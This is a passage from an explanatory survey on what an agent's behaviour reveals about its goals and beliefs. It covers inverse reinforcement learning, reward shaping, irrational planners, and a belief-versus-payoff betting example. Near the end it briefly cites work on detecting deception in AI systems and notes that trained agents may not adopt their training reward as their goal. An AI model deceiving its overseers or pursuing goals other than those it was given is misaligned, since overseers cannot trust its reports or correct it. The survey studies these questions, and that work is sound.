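Limited memory can break the guarantee. In the paper's version of the absent-minded driver, the motorway has endless identical exits and the driver must leave at the second. A driver with no memory who continues with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p). This is highest when the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit (p = 1/2), and it then equals 1/4. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated environment rewards leaving at the next one. A memoryless driver who almost always leaves would do better there than one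 who tosses a coin, so the updated attribution no longer fits the coin-tossing driver. Coin-tossing is also the only optimal policy for memoryless drivers, so a uniquely optimal policy need not be deterministic when memory is limited.

The companion paper gives an example in which the best limited agent doesn't act at random. An agent must take a special opening action and then copy each observation, which takes one of n values. Copying perfectly requires n memory states, and the opening action requires one more. With only n states, the best agent gives up copying one value and uses that state for the opening. After the opening, an agent that copied almost perfectly, with a tiny chance of repeating the opening action in one of its states, would do better. A goal can thus explain a limited agent's plan as a whole without explaining its behavior partway through.

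McGregor and colleagues also state that the guarantee still holds for a class of agents if any agent in the class could, after a particular history, switch to acting as another member would after that history, and the resulting agent would still belong to the class. A class of agents with a fixed number of memory states generally fails this condition, because recognising the history would take extra memory.

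### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an easier problem. The observer usually knows the environment, assumes the agent knows it too, and tries to infer only the reward. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, found that behaviour still doesn't determine the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons: a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal.

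Another source of ambiguity is reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step. Take γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. A robot now earns an extra 9 for entering the kitchen, loses 1 for each step it stays there and loses 10 for leaving. If it enters and leaves at the next step, it gains 9 and then loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9. If it stays forever, the losses of 1 also add up to 9 after discounting. Along any path, everything cancels except the starting value of Φ, which the robot can't change. Its behaviour therefore can't show whether it has these feelings about the kitchen or none.

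An agent that sometimes makes worse choices can reveal more than a perfect one, because the frequency of its choices shows how much better one action is than another. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at closely related models of this kind. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where σ is the size of the noise. Economists treat the apparent randomness as the effect of things that the person sees and the observer doesn't. Rearranging the equations gives

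r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V at the next state)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and V(s) is the value of being in that state. The observer can measure π but can choose any function V, and each choice gives a reward that fits. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 rewards to find. The choice probabilities supply 80 independent numbers, which leaves one free number for each state.

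A second environment can remove most of this freedom. If actions have different effects there, the expected value of the next state changes, and a reward that fitted the old behaviour by accident usually won't fit the new behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing the agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the environments to differ enough, based on the rank of a matrix. For instance, if the agent can't affect the weather in any of the environments, its choices will never show whether it likes rain.

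Observing an agent with different companions can help reveal its goals, just as observing it in different surroundings can. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers agents that care about each other's rewards as well as their own. Even an observer who knows how altruistic each agent is can't determine their rewards without seeing them in several groups. Once the observer has seen enough groups, not knowing how altruistic the agents are adds no further ambiguity.

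Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together all rewards that a given data source can't distinguish, much as a minimal state groups histories. If every reward in a group has the same optimal policies, an observer who only needs an optimal policy can use any of them.

### When the agent may be irrational

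These results assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or makes mistakes of a known kind. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases.

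For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Someone who wants to help the agent also can't avoid the risk of high regret, because Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that every policy the helper could follow has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward.

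More environments don't solve this problem, since a planner can also produce the agent's behaviour in each of them. A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Such a program can't be much shorter than one that describes the policy, because applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. Several useless explanations come close to that minimum:

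- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces this policy.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and takes whichever action pays most at once.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and takes whichever action pays least at once.

An explanation that people would accept has to describe the agent's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Including such facts probably makes a reasonable account of human preferences much longer than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support this step with examples and don't claim to prove it. Their results also assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

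Preferring simpler descriptions also doesn't distinguish a reward from its negative. An agent that tries to maximize a reward behaves exactly like one that tries to minimize the negative of that reward, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

Yet people constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

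### The trade-off in the box

Even a perfectly rational agent leaves this kind of ambiguity in the short form of the box. Suppose the bit stands for tomorrow's weather, with 1 for rain, and a correct bet wins an umbrella. The umbrella is worth more if it rains. The payoff ratio is the value of winning a bet on 1 divided by the value of winning a bet on 0. After three readings, the agent should bet on 1 if

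prior odds × payoff ratio × 4ᵈ > 1

The prior odds are the agent's odds on 1 before any reading. They express a belief and the payoff ratio expresses a goal, but only their product affects the bet:

| Prior odds × payoff ratio | Behaviour | States after one, two and three readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 64 | Always bets on 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 to 64 | Bets on 1 unless all three readings are 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
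| 1/4 to 4 | Bets on the more frequent value | 2, 3, 2 |
| 1/64 to 1/4 | Bets on 1 only if all three readings are 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Below 1/64 | Always bets on 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The minimal state and its actions show which row an agent belongs to. They don't show where the product lies within that range or how it divides into belief and goal. Consider three agents, each with a product of 1:

| Agent | Prior odds | Payoff ratio | Belief that the bit is 1 at d = 1 | Belief that the bit is 1 at d = −1 |
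| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 5 | 1/5 | 0.952 | 0.556 |
| Cleo | 1/5 | 5 | 0.444 | 0.048 |

All three bet on the more frequent value. At d = 1, Cleo thinks the bit is probably 0 but bets on 1, because a win on 1 is worth five times as much to her. At d = −1, Ben thinks the bit is probably 1 but bets on 0.

Changing the prizes reveals the exact product of an agent's prior odds and payoff ratio, but not either factor alone. Suppose someone offers two umbrellas for a correct bet on 1, then three, or half of one, and each agent values umbrellas in proportion to their number. The prize at which an agent switches its bet gives the product, which is 1 for all three agents. Comparing these prizes at different tallies also shows how strongly an agent trusts the readings, because each extra reading of 1 changes the switching prize by a factor of four. The prior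 odds can't be isolated because, like the payoff ratio, they enter every choice as a constant multiplier.

Lotteries don't help either. At d = 1, suppose each agent chooses between a bet that gives an umbrella if the bit is 1 and a lottery that gives an umbrella with probability λ regardless of the bit. All three prefer the bet when λ is below 0.8 and the lottery when it is above. An observer who took 0.8 for the agent's belief would be right about Ada and wrong about Ben and Cleo. Nayebi's lotteries recover an agent's probabilities because the agent in that setting cares only about winning, so a prize is worth the same to it whatever happens in the test.

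### What would narrow the choice

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. An observer who sees an agent's actions and knows its desires can infer something about its beliefs, but for AI systems the observer often knows neither the beliefs nor the desires.

An observer can supply a missing part by assuming that the agent understands its world. Economists used this approach to infer Danish car buyers' preferences from the choices they made under high taxes on new cars, and then to predict the effects of other taxes. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of Google Maps that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But if the agent is mistaken, the observer will take its errors for preferences. Someone who assumed that Levine's pizza drone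 had a correct map would conclude that it wanted to leave the pizza on the highway. An observer who assumed that Ben knew the coin was fair would wrongly infer that a win on 1 and a win on 0 were worth about the same to him.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers every world model that fits the agent's behaviour, rather than choosing one, and examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation under any of them. This is safer than relying on one guess, but it may leave many actions possible.

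If the observer instead knows the goal, behaviour can reveal beliefs, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem on changed environments. Rawat and Rust discuss tennis, where a server presumably wants to win, so the choice of serve shows which serves the player expects to work. A trained AI system's goal is harder to know, even for the people who trained it. Levine notes that an agent trained to maximise a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially when it acts in surroundings unlike those it was trained in.

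Varied situations help most when they change the agent's belief but not its goal. Suppose someone tells the three agents that the coin is fair, and they believe it. Ada's behaviour stays the same. Ben's product falls to 1/5, so he bets on 1 only after three ones. Cleo's rises to 5, so she bets on 0 only after three zeros. Once announcements are included among the possible observations, the three no longer have the same minimal behavioural state. The test works only if the observer can assume that the agents understand and trust the announcement. McGregor and colleagues already suppose that the observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of observations, and without such assumptions even that isn't enough.

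Simplicity doesn't distinguish the three agents either. The shortest account of their bets is "bet on the more frequent value", which includes neither odds nor payoffs. An observer may find Ada's even odds and equal payoffs the most natural explanation, but that preference doesn't come from the bets.

Another option is to learn from agents whose beliefs and goals are already known. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a network to infer agents' beliefs and goals from their movements, using simulated agents for which the simulator supplies the true answers. The network can choose only among beliefs and goals defined in advance, and the simulated agents take nearly the shortest path to their goals. The paper doesn't argue that behaviour alone would identify their beliefs and goals. Nobody has correct answers to train on for an unfamiliar AI system.

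Examining an agent's internals could distinguish its beliefs from its goals if it stores them separately. Suppose a researcher finds two numbers in Ben's memory and suspects that they are his prior odds and his payoff ratio. Overwriting the prior odds should change both his bets and his forecasts of the next reading, while overwriting the payoff ratio should change only his bets. This test resembles the experiments in which Ehrlich and colleagues replaced beliefs inside a transformer, but it also requires the researcher to find the agent's goals.

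The agent might not store odds or payoffs that a researcher could overwrite. It could store only the rule "bet on 1 if the tally is positive". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* says there may sometimes be no fact about which of several similar beliefs a system has.
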